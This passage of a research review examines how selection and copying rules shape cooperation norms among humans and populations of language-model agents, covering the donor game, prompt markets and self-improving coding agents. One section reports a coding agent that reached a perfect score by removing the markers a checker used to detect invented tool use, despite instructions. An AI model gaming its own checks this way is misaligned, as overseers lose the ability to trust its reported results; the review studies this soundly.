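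Apesteguia and colleagues proved that this difference appears under a wide class of copying rules, provided people never switch to an action that did worse than their own and sometimes switch to the best one they see. In the long run, people who watch rivals should compete until profits reach zero, while profits should stay near 900 for people who watch their counterparts. They also simulated 60 rounds in which players copied the best action they saw but chose at random a fifth of the time. The table gives average profits over the last 30 rounds.

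| What players saw | Simulated profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Same role in other groups | 855 | 805 |
| Both | 591 | 691 |
| Rivals in their own group | 205 | 605 |

Profits did not differ significantly in the first round. By the second half they were in the predicted order, and each difference was statistically significant. But the profit gap between watching rivals and watching counterparts was 200 points, less than a third of the simulated gap.

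The individual choices help to explain the shortfall. About 58 percent of them fitted the rule of copying the best action or staying put, compared with 35 percent for simulated players who chose at random. Only a tenth of the participants followed the rule more than 80 percent of the time. Players often tried an output that they had not just seen anyone use. They also copied rivals more readily than counterparts, which is odd because, as far as they knew, the roles could have had different payoffs, so copying someone in the same role would have been safer.

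Watching counterparts did not make players cooperate either. The comparison removed the reward for hurting rivals, and players earned somewhat less than the 900 that each would earn at the Nash equilibrium. Each would have earned 1,200 if all three firms had kept output at the lowest level.

### Copying successful groups

Comparison across groups can promote cooperation more if people judge each group as a whole. In van den Berg's dilemma, members of a group with four cooperators and one free rider average 32 points, while members of a group with one cooperator and four free riders average 8. Someone who copies a random member of the higher-scoring group will copy a cooperator four times out of five. But the free rider in that group earns 48 points, the most of all ten people, so anyone who looks for the most successful individual will copy the free rider, even after choosing the better group.

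Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, examined these ways of copying in a mathematical model where each individual belongs to one or more overlapping groups. They calculated how much a contributor must get back from each unit it contributes before cooperators outnumber free riders in the long run. In five networks based on political collaboration, this threshold averaged 0.10 units when people copied random members of successful groups. It rose to 0.85 when they favoured successful individuals within successful groups, and to 1.21 when they looked only at individual success. Above 1, contributors get back more than they put in, so on average, copying based only on individual success favoured cooperation in these networks only when contributing was already in each individual's own interest.

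These calculations assume that differences in payoff affect copying only weakly, and the model also assumes a rule for how people use what they see. Van den Berg's participants saw no information about other groups, so we cannot infer from their behaviour whether people would look at a group's average when they could also see one member's higher earnings.

### How far the laboratory resembles a market

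Earnings were unusually easy to see in these experiments. For a fee worth two cents, van den Berg's participants could learn exactly what two others had earned in the last round of an unchanging game. A firm in a market may learn of a rival's profits months later, if at all, and will struggle to tell which decision produced them. Van den Berg and colleagues discuss a study of a social dilemma in 14 Indian villages that found neither conformist nor success-based copying. They argue that the study could have missed a mixture of the two because its analysis assumed that everyone learns in the same way. The result may also mean that people copy less outside a laboratory.

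Other work also finds that people differ in what makes them switch. Hedrih (2026), in *Highly intelligent people are more likely to ditch old habits*, reports on a study in which more intelligent participants were more likely to adopt new solutions, particularly better ones. Participants who were more open to experience also switched more, but to solutions that were equally good or worse. A population's response to visible success may therefore depend on its members' intelligence and openness.

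Experimenters also usually decide whom participants observe, as *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) points out, whereas people outside the laboratory choose for themselves. In an experiment described in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (2025), participants could choose. They clearly preferred partners who performed well and made few random choices, although some theory suggests that a partner who explores more is more informative. Participants with this preference also relied more on imitation. The experiment studied learning, not cooperation, but its result makes it less likely that people pay attention to success only because experimenters show it to them.

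When people can't see how successful others are, copying the majority may be their best option. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, note that conformity helps when the people observed face the same task as the observer and does harm when they face a different one. A newcomer who can see only what is popular may not know whether the majority face the same task.

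## Experiments in which language-model agents are removed or copied by score

In the experiments with people, participants chose whom to copy. When the players are language models, a program can remove low scorers and copy high scorers by a fixed rule, as in a computer simulation, while the agents can still read, reason and argue. A change across generations may then occur because selection favoured some agents, because the model tends to change prompts in a certain direction whenever it rewrites them, or because the agents reasoned about their situation and acted on it.

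### Whether generosity can spread when the richest half survives

Later studies build on Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. The program pairs them in each round. One agent in each pair gives away as much as it likes, and the other receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no two meet more than once, so a recipient can never repay its donor. But each donor sees what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the agent that received that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. A generous agent can therefore earn a reputation that brings gifts from others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity.

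Between the ten generations, new agents replace the poorer half. They see each survivor's final score and adapt the survivors' strategies. Agents that receive in the last round end up richer than those that give, so each generation plays the game twice, with the roles reversed the second time, and the program averages the two results.

Generous agents start at a disadvantage under this rule. When an agent gives away 10 units, one rival gains 20, so the donor falls almost 12 units further behind the average of its eleven rivals. It can recover only if later donors reward it.

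Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models, and all the agents in a run used the same model. In a second version, donors could also spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

| Model | Average wealth over ten generations | Effect of adding punishment | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | Wealth rose further | 0.06% |
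| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable change | Wealth fell sharply | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly | Little change | 1.65% |

The Gemini agents did not gain from punishing so often. A punisher spends 10 units to take 20 from one rival. This lowers the average of its eleven rivals by less than 2, so the punisher falls behind that average. If it were compared only with the rival it punished, the same act would have put it ahead.

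Results differed greatly between runs. Claude agents built up cooperation in three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of their units, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two runs where cooperation failed to develop. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of initial generosity to avoid ending up in mutual defection. Five runs are weak evidence for such a threshold, because the two runs with the lowest starting values would also be the two that failed one time in ten by chance.

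Other changes to the game had less effect. With gifts multiplied by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, Claude agents still became more cooperative, Gemini agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents became less cooperative. When donors could see only one step of history, cooperation among Claude agents rose less, which suggests that reputation accounted for part of the increase.

All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. A limited literature search found no replication of the donor game with newer models. The closest result comes from *CoopEval* (2026), which starts with a mixture of models and shifts the population towards those that perform better, whereas only strategies could evolve in the donor game. Cooperative outcomes reached 90 to 100 percent in games with added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. Better-performing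 models displaced GPT-4o, among others.

### What the agents knew about the rule

Vallinder and Hughes told every agent that its goal was to finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half would survive. An agent given this information can write a strategy designed to survive. New agents were also told that the advice came from winners. The changes over ten generations therefore combine selection with deliberate adaptation to the rule, and the design cannot separate them.

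*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects to this on broader grounds. It argues that when the experimenter supplies both the goal and the payoffs, the outcome follows largely from the payoff structure. Such an experiment can show that language models can sustain a norm, but not what they would treat as important if nobody told them, as when a purchasing agent is instructed to get a good deal but also tends to help the supplier's agent. The objection is fair for deployment, but payoffs cannot fully explain the donor game results, because three models with identical payoffs and instructions reached different outcomes.

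Anagnou and Salge also propose three tests for whether a shared behaviour is a norm. First, agents must become more alike in that behaviour. Second, the behaviour should disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another, unless they have already internalised it. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions should be able to settle on different behaviours, since otherwise the situation alone determines the outcome. The differences between Claude runs fit the third test. Shortening the history was a partial version of the second test, because it made it harder for agents to reward generous ones.

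### A control in which survival is random

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their market so that the agents could not respond to the payment rule. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a different system prompt, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts for new agents was told the payment rule.

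Every agent started with a balance of 1,000 and received 100 per answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right at least 80 percent of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, agents paid 1 for every token, or word fragment, they wrote, so they broke even at 100 tokens per problem. At the start, the average agent would have lost about the same amount per round in both markets, 215 in the first and 209 in the second. A rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable survivors replaced each bankrupt agent. In the neutral control, both removal and copying were random.

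| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These are averages over ten runs per condition. Charging for tokens nearly destroyed accuracy, although the token market neither penalized nor favored wrong answers. Accuracy fell with token use because the model gets hard arithmetic right mainly when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82, and it was almost as high in the neutral control, so selection did not create it. By the last rounds, prompts in the token market contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

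The rise in the neutral control was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real tendency. The model may write longer and more careful prompts whenever someone asks it for a variation.

This possibility is a reason to compare both markets with the control, not just with their own starting levels. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose 57 points but ended only 27 points above the control. That difference is probably too low an estimate of selection's effect, because the control rewrote prompts more often. Each control run replaced 48 agents, against about 19 in the accuracy market, so any bias in the rewriting had more chances to accumulate in the control. The token market replaced about as many agents as the control, which makes that comparison cleaner. Accuracy there fell 27 points from its starting level but ended 57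 points below the control, so the before-and-after change understates the effect of selection.

Of the 20 founding agents in each run, an average of 6.7 still had descendants in the last round of the neutral control, so chance alone eliminated two thirds of the lineages. An average of 5.1 lineages remained in the accuracy market but only 1.3 in the token market, where the whole final population descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs. In those eight runs, any other habit in the winning founder's prompt could have spread to every agent along with its brevity.

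Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, and their agents never interacted, so no norm could form. The experiment still shows that selection on prompts can change behaviour without any agent knowing about the selection.

### What the missing control means for the donor game

No comparable control exists for the donor game, though its results suggest one would be useful. In terms of the Price equation, average generosity can rise because generous agents survive or because new agents are more generous than the survivors whose advice they read. Vallinder and Hughes report signs of both. In the most successful Claude run, the survivors had been more generous than the discarded agents in six generations, compared with two in the most successful GPT-4o run. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The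 difference between the models could therefore come largely from how each rewrites advice. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and describe the effect of selection in these figures as quite weak.

A neutral version of the experiment would keep six agents at random and pass on their strategies. The original instructions tell new agents that the advice comes from the best performers, so the experimenter would have to decide whether to keep that sentence. Dropping it would change the agents' beliefs as well as the selection rule. Running both random and score-based survival, with and without the sentence, would separate the two effects.

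### Punishment that agents argue about

Agents have little to say to one another in the donor game, but in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, seven GPT-4 agents discuss one another's conduct as they play a version of Axelrod's norms game. Each agent earns about 50 points by taking a test or about 30 more by cheating. The program then announces the scores, which reveal who cheated. The agents take turns speaking, and a speaker can punish another agent by name. The speaker then loses 20 points and the target loses 90.

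The best-known result comes from runs without any selection. The experimenters assigned each agent a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness, then observed ten discussions for each combination of high and low levels. Agents that were both bold and vengeful punished the most, but their discussions varied widely. In some runs nobody punished anyone. In two runs, an honest agent punished a cheater and another cheater retaliated. In two runs, almost everyone cheated, and the agents then punished those who had punished cheating, accusing them of disrupting order.

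The paper classifies this as a kind of metanorm, though it works in the opposite direction to Axelrod's, which punished those who let cheating pass. Nobody copied or removed agents by score in these runs, so the behaviour must have come from the assigned personalities and from how GPT-4 reasoned about the situation. The runs show that enforcement can protect a harmful norm as readily as a useful one, but they are not evidence about what selection favours.

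A separate experiment ran the same game for 40 generations with selection. The top two scorers left two copies each, the middle three left one each, and the bottom two left none. In each generation, one agent had one of its traits changed at random. Boldness and vengefulness were scattered at first, then converged and circled around middle values, while punishment rose and later settled.

The convergence is weak evidence of selection because the population had only seven agents. Even if the ranking had been random, all seven would have descended from a single founder after about 18 generations on average, less than half the length of the experiment. A control with random ranking would have shown how much of the convergence was due to chance.

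The experimenters then replaced the numerical traits with personality descriptions of about ten words, which the model rephrased from one generation to the next. Cheating became common in one of the five trials, while in two others the cheaters soon disappeared. The rule was the same each time, so the starting personalities and chance were enough to produce opposite norms. These different outcomes satisfy Anagnou and Salge's third test. Their second test would require removing the option to punish, which the experimenters did not do in any run.

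### Choosing parents from an archive

Studies of agents that improve their own code come closer to comparing selection rules. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent built around a language model whose weights never change. In each of 80 steps, the program chooses a parent from an archive of agents. Another model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement, which the parent then makes to a copy of its own code. If the new agent still works, it enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The program never removes agents from the archive, so all the selection happens in the choice of parents.

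Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of test tasks that agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ the number of working children it already has. The agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-10(\alpha_i-0.5)\right)}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

One factor in the selection rule favours high scorers, and the other favours agents that the program has rarely used. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible. Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as roughly proportional to performance, but it is much steeper at low scores. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks has about ten times the weight of one that solves 20 percent, compared with two and a half times under strictly proportional selection. Once the 50 percent agent has produced nine working children, its weight is almost the same as that of a childless agent at 20 percent.

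Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with two simpler rules for choosing parents. The table shows the best results on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The starting agent solved 20 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench and 14 percent on Polyglot.

| Rule for choosing the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
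|---|---|---|
| Weighted draw from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The weighted draw scored higher on both benchmarks than always copying the best agent. Zhang and colleagues explain that weaker agents can lead to better ones. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that always copies the best agent would not have copied either one. The explanation is plausible, but most of these figures come from a single run. Three runs of the weighted draw on Polyglot gave similar results (mean 40.7 percent, standard deviation 2.3), while one run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

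*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) points out that the rule of always using the latest agent resembles a neutral control. Each working child replaces its parent regardless of score, so the run shows what the edits achieve without selection, and they achieved very little. Even in the run with the weighted archive, an average edit raised the SWE-bench score by only about one point, repairing about seven tasks but breaking about six others.

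He also found that 12 of 145 edits repaired the failures that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. He then simulated the system with edits that were useless on average but varied in quality. The best simulated agent typically reached 51 percent with the weighted archive and 24 percent with the latest-agent rule, compared with 50 and 23 percent in the real runs. Selection among undirected changes is therefore enough to explain the progress, but the simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it cannot rule out other explanations.

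Godfrey-Smith argues that selection explains less when someone designs the variants. Here, a language model proposed every edit to fix an observed fault, yet the population seems to have improved mainly because the program kept building on the edits that happened to work.

### A perfect score for hiding the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes claimed to have run a test and reported a result when it had run nothing. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted the tool use as invented.

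One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. Its code no longer recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring program found none. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the score, partly by deleting claims about tools that it had not used. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents during editing, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when the agents could see that code.

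A rule that always copies the top scorer would have made the dishonest agent the parent of every later one. A weighted draw would also have favoured it, but left the honest agent some chance of being copied. If the formula treated a 2.0 on this test as a perfect score, its exclusion of perfect scorers would have stopped the trick from spreading. That protection would have been accidental, and an agent that cheated its way to a 1.9 would not have been excluded.

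Several successors change the selection regime:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the success of all its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), because a good coder is not always a good ancestor.
- The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes, evolves a reviewing agent together with the coding agent, so part of the scoring changes along with the agents.
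- *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps a weighted draw like the original's in its main experiments, but also reports preliminary trials in which the system tries to improve its own rule for choosing parents.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) focuses instead on how variants are produced, and compares agents with one another to guide the next edit. All of these systems aim to improve task performance. A system that can edit its own selection rule adds another risk, because an agent could gain descendants by changing how the program counts success.

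### Survival against mate choice

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varies what agents must do to leave descendants. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet move around a grid, where they can gather food, trade or attack one another. In the survival games, every agent loses a fixed amount of food each turn and dies when it has none left. In the mate-choice game, eight agents can propose reproduction and the other eight decide whether to accept. Agents in this game lose 2 units of food per turn, the same as in the survival game in the table.

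| | Mild survival game | Mate-choice game |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 60 | 40 |
| Attacks | 76 | 0 |
| Trades | 11 | 6 |
| Survivors | 3 of 16 | 12 of 19 |

A second survival game with the same settings produced 85 attacks. The mate-choice game was shorter, but that alone can hardly explain a drop to zero attacks, and its smaller grid should have brought agents into contact more often. However, it was run only once. Its agents could also send messages and reproduce, which gave them alternatives to fighting, so their instructions also differed. Any of these differences could have removed the aggression.

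The result also provides little evidence about evolution, because the mate-choice game produced three offspring, which inherited physical attributes such as strength, not behavior, and every new game started afresh. The comparison shows how one model reacts to two descriptions of its situation. An operator might see a similar immediate effect after telling agents about a new selection rule, before the rule had removed or copied any of them.

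Pasichnyk also ran a series of six survival games with the same food supply and charges between 2 and 7. The number of trades peaked at 29 under a charge of 5 and fell to 8 under a charge of 7. Pasichnyk interprets this as evidence that cooperation flourishes under moderate pressure. But the game with a charge of 7 ended after 20 turns because all but one of the agents had died. Its agents made 0.40 trades per turn, compared with 0.48 under a charge of 5. Much of the drop from 29 trades to 8 therefore reflects how soon the agents died.

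### One population under several rules

The literature search found no experiment that measured the norms of one population of interacting language-model agents while keeping the task and scoring fixed and changing only the rule that turns scores into copies. Zhang and colleagues varied the rule, but they measured coding ability in agents that work alone. Pilgrim and colleagues kept the task and starting prompt the same while changing which agents survived, but their two markets differed in what counted as success, and both used the same combination of bankruptcy and copying from the top five.

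*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment for cooperation. Its models play a game in which a group of six must raise enough money to avoid a risk of collective loss. The paper treats each model as a fixed strategy and calculates which would prevail if strategies were kept or copied according to their payoffs, in populations of 6 and 30. In the population of 6, agents can copy only members of their own group, and this is when harming others helps an agent most. Because selection happens only in the calculation, the agents never experience changes in the population and cannot respond to them.

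*Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) suggests how to compare selection rules directly. It trained small neural networks, far simpler than today's language models, to communicate with one another. At intervals the program replaced some of them with untrained networks, choosing which to remove at random, by age or by lowest fitness. Researchers could make the same kind of change to the donor game by altering only the step that picks the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes published their code, and in 2024 a full run of ten generations cost them $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

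## Experiments in which agents are imitated or selected as groups

An operator who runs agents in teams can rank individual agents or whole teams. Even when the scores are the same, this choice can determine whether a norm spreads or disappears. When users copy one another and no operator ranks the agents, the groups in which agents meet still affect which agents look worth copying.

### Ranking agents or ranking teams

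Take two teams of four agents. Each agent has 1 unit, which it can keep or put into its team's pool. The pool doubles, and all four members share it equally. Team A has three contributors and one free rider, while team B has one contributor and three free riders.

| | Contributor's score | Free rider's score | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Team B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Half of the eight agents contribute. If the operator copies individuals in proportion to their scores, the contributors' expected share falls to 42 percent. If the operator instead replaces team B with a copy of team A, their share rises to 75 percent. Biologists use the term "group selection" for selection between whole groups.

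When the operator copies individuals, the Price equation adds the effects of selection between teams and within them. Members of team A leave more copies than members of team B, which by itself would raise the contributors' share by about 4 points. But free riders outscore contributors within both teams, which lowers the share by 12.5 points.

The standard objection to group selection is that a free rider earns more than the contributors in its group, so selfishness spreads within every group, including the best one. Once a copy of team A has replaced team B, the teams are identical, and ranking them has no effect. If the operator then goes back to copying individuals in proportion to score and the two teams stay alike, the contributors' share falls from 75 percent to 64, 50 and then 34 percent over three generations.

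A software operator can avoid this problem by copying only whole teams, with all their prompts. A free rider then gains nothing by outscoring its teammates. Rewriting a prompt might still turn a contributor into a free rider, but a team with one free rider scores 7 in total and a team with none scores 8, so ranking teams by total score selects against the change. However, each team now gains by harming the others.

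An operator can also keep copying individuals but base part of each agent's score on its team's result. *Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons* (2020) simulates this in a public goods game. When agents reproduced according to only their own payoffs, cooperation began only when the game multiplied contributions by at least 5. Giving the team average more weight lowered this threshold. The same pattern can be calculated for a group of five. If an agent's own payoff has weight $i$ and the team average has weight $1-i$, contributing raises the agent's score when the multiplier exceeds $1+4i$. With equal weights, any multiplier above 3 is enough.

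Celiktemel and colleagues compared individual and group selection of prompts in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, the prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection and remained prosocial under group selection. This result agrees with the example of the two teams, and concerns the unit of selection rather than the formula that turns scores into copies. Prompts that start out prosocial might also stay that way because the model tends to write prosocial prompts. A control in which groups survive at random would show how much of the result comes from ranking the groups.

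### Users who copy better-paid users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each run an AI assistant and copy one another's choices. They first asked three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. They requested a collective attitude in half of the prompts, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and a selfish attitude in the other half. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a short program, producing 512 programs for every combination of model, attitude and game.

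Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players learn only how many of the others cooperated in the previous round.

- **Public goods:** the rules are the same as in the team example, with contributions doubled and shared.
- **Collective risk:** each player keeps 1 unit or gives it up, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group gives.
- **Common pool:** players harvest a shared stock. It regrows fully if everyone shows restraint, but is gone after one round if everyone takes the larger amount.

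In every generation, the simulation put users into random groups until each had played at least four games. Each user then met one other user at random and decided by the Fermi rule whether to copy that user's model and attitude. A user who switched drew a new program from the matching set, because people seldom know the exact strategy that someone else's assistant follows. Models and attitudes also occasionally changed at random. Willis and colleagues ran the 2,000-generation simulation 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

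The table shows the percentage of users with the collective attitude and the group's welfare, scaled from 0 (the worst possible total payoff) to 100 (the best). The main experiment used $\beta=1$.

| Game | Group size | Collective users, β = 0.25 / 1 / 4 | Welfare, β = 0.25 / 1 / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 53 / 40 / 18 | 71 / 65 / 49 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 26 / 18 / 24 | 67 / 57 / 56 |
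| Common pool | 4 | 61 / 56 / 12 | 83 / 91 / 94 |
| Public goods | 64 | 23 / 11 / 4 | 19 / 4 / 1 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 24 / 9 / 3 | 26 / 23 / 24 |
| Common pool | 64 | 36 / 19 / 6 | 24 / 15 / 8 |

With random copying, half of the users would have the collective attitude on average, because random changes favour neither attitude. Selection at $\beta=1$ therefore worked against the collective attitude in every case except the common pool game with groups of four, where selection slightly favoured it. Small groups mostly slowed the spread of selfishness without reversing it.

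In the public goods game, a welfare of 4 means that players made 4 percent of the possible contributions. The 23 in the collective risk game is no better a result, since a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24. That score is above zero because the worst outcome in this game is for a group to fall one contributor short, when the others have given up their units for nothing.

### Why smaller groups did better

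Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Their simulation doesn't copy whole groups, but random grouping produces some groups that contain only collective users. If those groups earn far more than the rest, they can raise the average earnings of collective users across the population, even though selfish users earn more in every mixed group.

Suppose that collective agents in the public goods game contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. (Gemini's collective strategies were close to this.) Selfish agents never contribute. In a group of four collective agents, each earns 40 points over 20 rounds. In a mixed group, contributions stop after the first round, and each selfish agent finishes 1 point ahead of each collective one. When half of the population is collective, one collective agent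 in eight has three collective partners, which raises the average for collective agents to 22.6 points, against 20.8 for selfish ones.

Collective agents keep this advantage as long as they make up more than about 30 percent of the population. In groups of 64, they would need to make up about 95 percent of it, because a single selfish member ends contributions for everybody.

Selfish play also gains a larger advantage as groups grow. The multiplier in the public goods game stays at 2, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but about 3 percent in a group of 64. In the common pool game, a player who always overharvests among players who always show restraint earns about 46 points in a group of four, compared with 40 for restraint. In a group of 64 it earns about 79, because the damage to the stock falls almost entirely on others. This larger advantage explains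 part of the difference between the two group sizes, and that part would remain even if no group were ever purely collective. Raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would restore the contributor's return to one half and help separate the two explanations.

Chance in how users are grouped seems to matter little. Willis and colleagues increased the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which makes each user's score a better estimate of that user's average. The share of collective users changed by no more than two percentage points in any game.

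Small groups favor the collective attitude, except in the collective risk game. Only half of the group needs to contribute in that game, but many collective strategies contribute anyway. A selfish agent among them can keep its unit and still receive the benefit, without putting that benefit at risk. Selfish users therefore spread even in groups of four, although those groups did much better than groups of 64.

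### Stronger selection and misleading labels

Raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 4 reduced the share of collective users in every row of the table except the collective risk game with groups of four, where it fell and then partly recovered. Selection at $\beta=1$ is mild here because all scores lie between 0 and 1, so a user with the worst possible score copies one with the best possible score only 73 percent of the time. That figure is 56 percent at $\beta=0.25$ and 98 percent at $\beta=4$.

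Welfare did not always fall when the share of collective users fell. In the common pool game with groups of four, strong selection left 12 percent of users with the collective attitude and 87 percent with Gemini and the selfish attitude, yet welfare rose to 94. Gemini's selfish strategies did well together in small groups, so imitation spread strategies that preserved the stock even though they were labelled selfish.

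GPT's selfish strategies almost never contributed when they played the public goods game among themselves. In groups of 64, with imitation at $\beta=1$, they made up 65 percent of the population in that game and 80 percent in the collective risk game. Two users who give their assistants the same instruction can therefore introduce quite different norms if the assistants run on different models. A firm that monitored only the instructions would have missed both Gemini's restraint and GPT's low contributions.

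### When the whole population sits at one table

Small numbers had the opposite effect in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, which used a population of six. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raises 120 units, a fair share of 20 each, everyone keeps what is left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a known probability.

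Everyone at a table faces the same risk of catastrophe, so unless loss is certain, a player who contributes less than another has a higher expected payoff. A population of six forms a single table, so imitation favours the player who contributes least.

Among the five models tested, that was usually Qwen3-235B. It tended to contribute 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When a group needed one more round of fair shares to reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing in 92 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

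For a population of six at 90 percent risk, the calculation weighted each model's success rate with copies of itself by the model's long-run share, which gave an average of 47 percent. Choosing a model at random would have given an average of 76 percent. At moderate and high risk, the favoured model switched from Qwen to Gemini once the population reached seven or eight agents.

A simplified case shows why one or two extra agents can matter so much. Suppose one player drops out in the last round, everyone else pays the fair share, and any table of players that includes the dropout misses the target by 2 units. Tables are drawn at random from the population. The expected payoffs are shown below.

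| Risk of loss | Dropout | Fair-share agents, population of 6 | Population of 7 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 16.9 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 19.7 |

In a population of six, every fair-share agent shares a table with the dropout and is harmed by its decision. With seven agents, one in six of a fair-share agent's possible tables excludes the dropout, and the 20 points it earns there raise its average above the dropout's score at moderate and high risk. At 10 percent risk, missing the target lowers expected scores so little that the dropout stays slightly ahead even in a population of 30. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Qwen likewise remained the favoured model at low risk in both populations.

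The simplified case covers only a single dropout. If dropouts are common, every table fails and dropouts outscore fair-share agents in a population of any size. But at 90 percent risk they lead by only about 0.2 points, a gap small enough for fair-share agents to spread by chance. By contrast, a lone dropout in a population of 30 trails by almost 15 points. This probably helps to explain why Gemini's advantage did not hold up under weak selection, where even a large score gap has little effect on which agents spread.

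Leaving a rival out of the calculation could also change which model was favoured. Prompt wording might matter too. After the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, while Gemini's stayed at 20.0. With the edited prompt, a population of six would presumably have favoured a different model, though still one that contributed little.

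### Small groups in a large population

The two papers' results are consistent once the size of the group that plays together is distinguished from the size of the population an agent might copy from. Willis and colleagues varied the group size and kept the population at 512. In their groups of four, a user plays with about 12 others per generation, so there is only about a 2 percent chance that the user it considers copying was one of them. Lowering the other three players' payoffs therefore does little for a user's standing among the 512. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six agents always play together, and only the population size changes. When the population is also six, an agent gains from anything that lowers the others' payoffs more than its own, as in Schaffer's account of spite.

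For an operator, this suggests keeping working groups small and comparing each agent with many others. An agent that shares a resource with three others suffers more from its own overuse than one that shares it with 63. If it is also compared with hundreds of agents, it has little to gain by hurting its partners.

The evidence for each half of this advice comes from a separate set of games, and neither comparison isolates a single cause. In Willis and colleagues' games, changing the group size also changed the incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a larger population changed whom agents could copy, but also which agents met and how easily a type could die out by chance.

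Selection is also stronger in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* than in Willis and colleagues' simulation, although both papers set $\beta$ to 1. When scores differ by 2 units out of 40, an agent in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* copies the higher scorer 88 percent of the time. Willis and colleagues rescale scores to run from 0 to 1, so an agent in their simulation copies the higher scorer only 51 percent of the time when the gap is the same relative size.

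### Copying in proportion to payoff

The Moran process is a form of proportional selection that replaces one agent at a time. At each step, the program copies an agent chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. Without mutation, one type eventually makes up the whole population. If payoffs made no difference, each type's chance of doing so would equal its starting share, which provides a neutral benchmark without extra runs.

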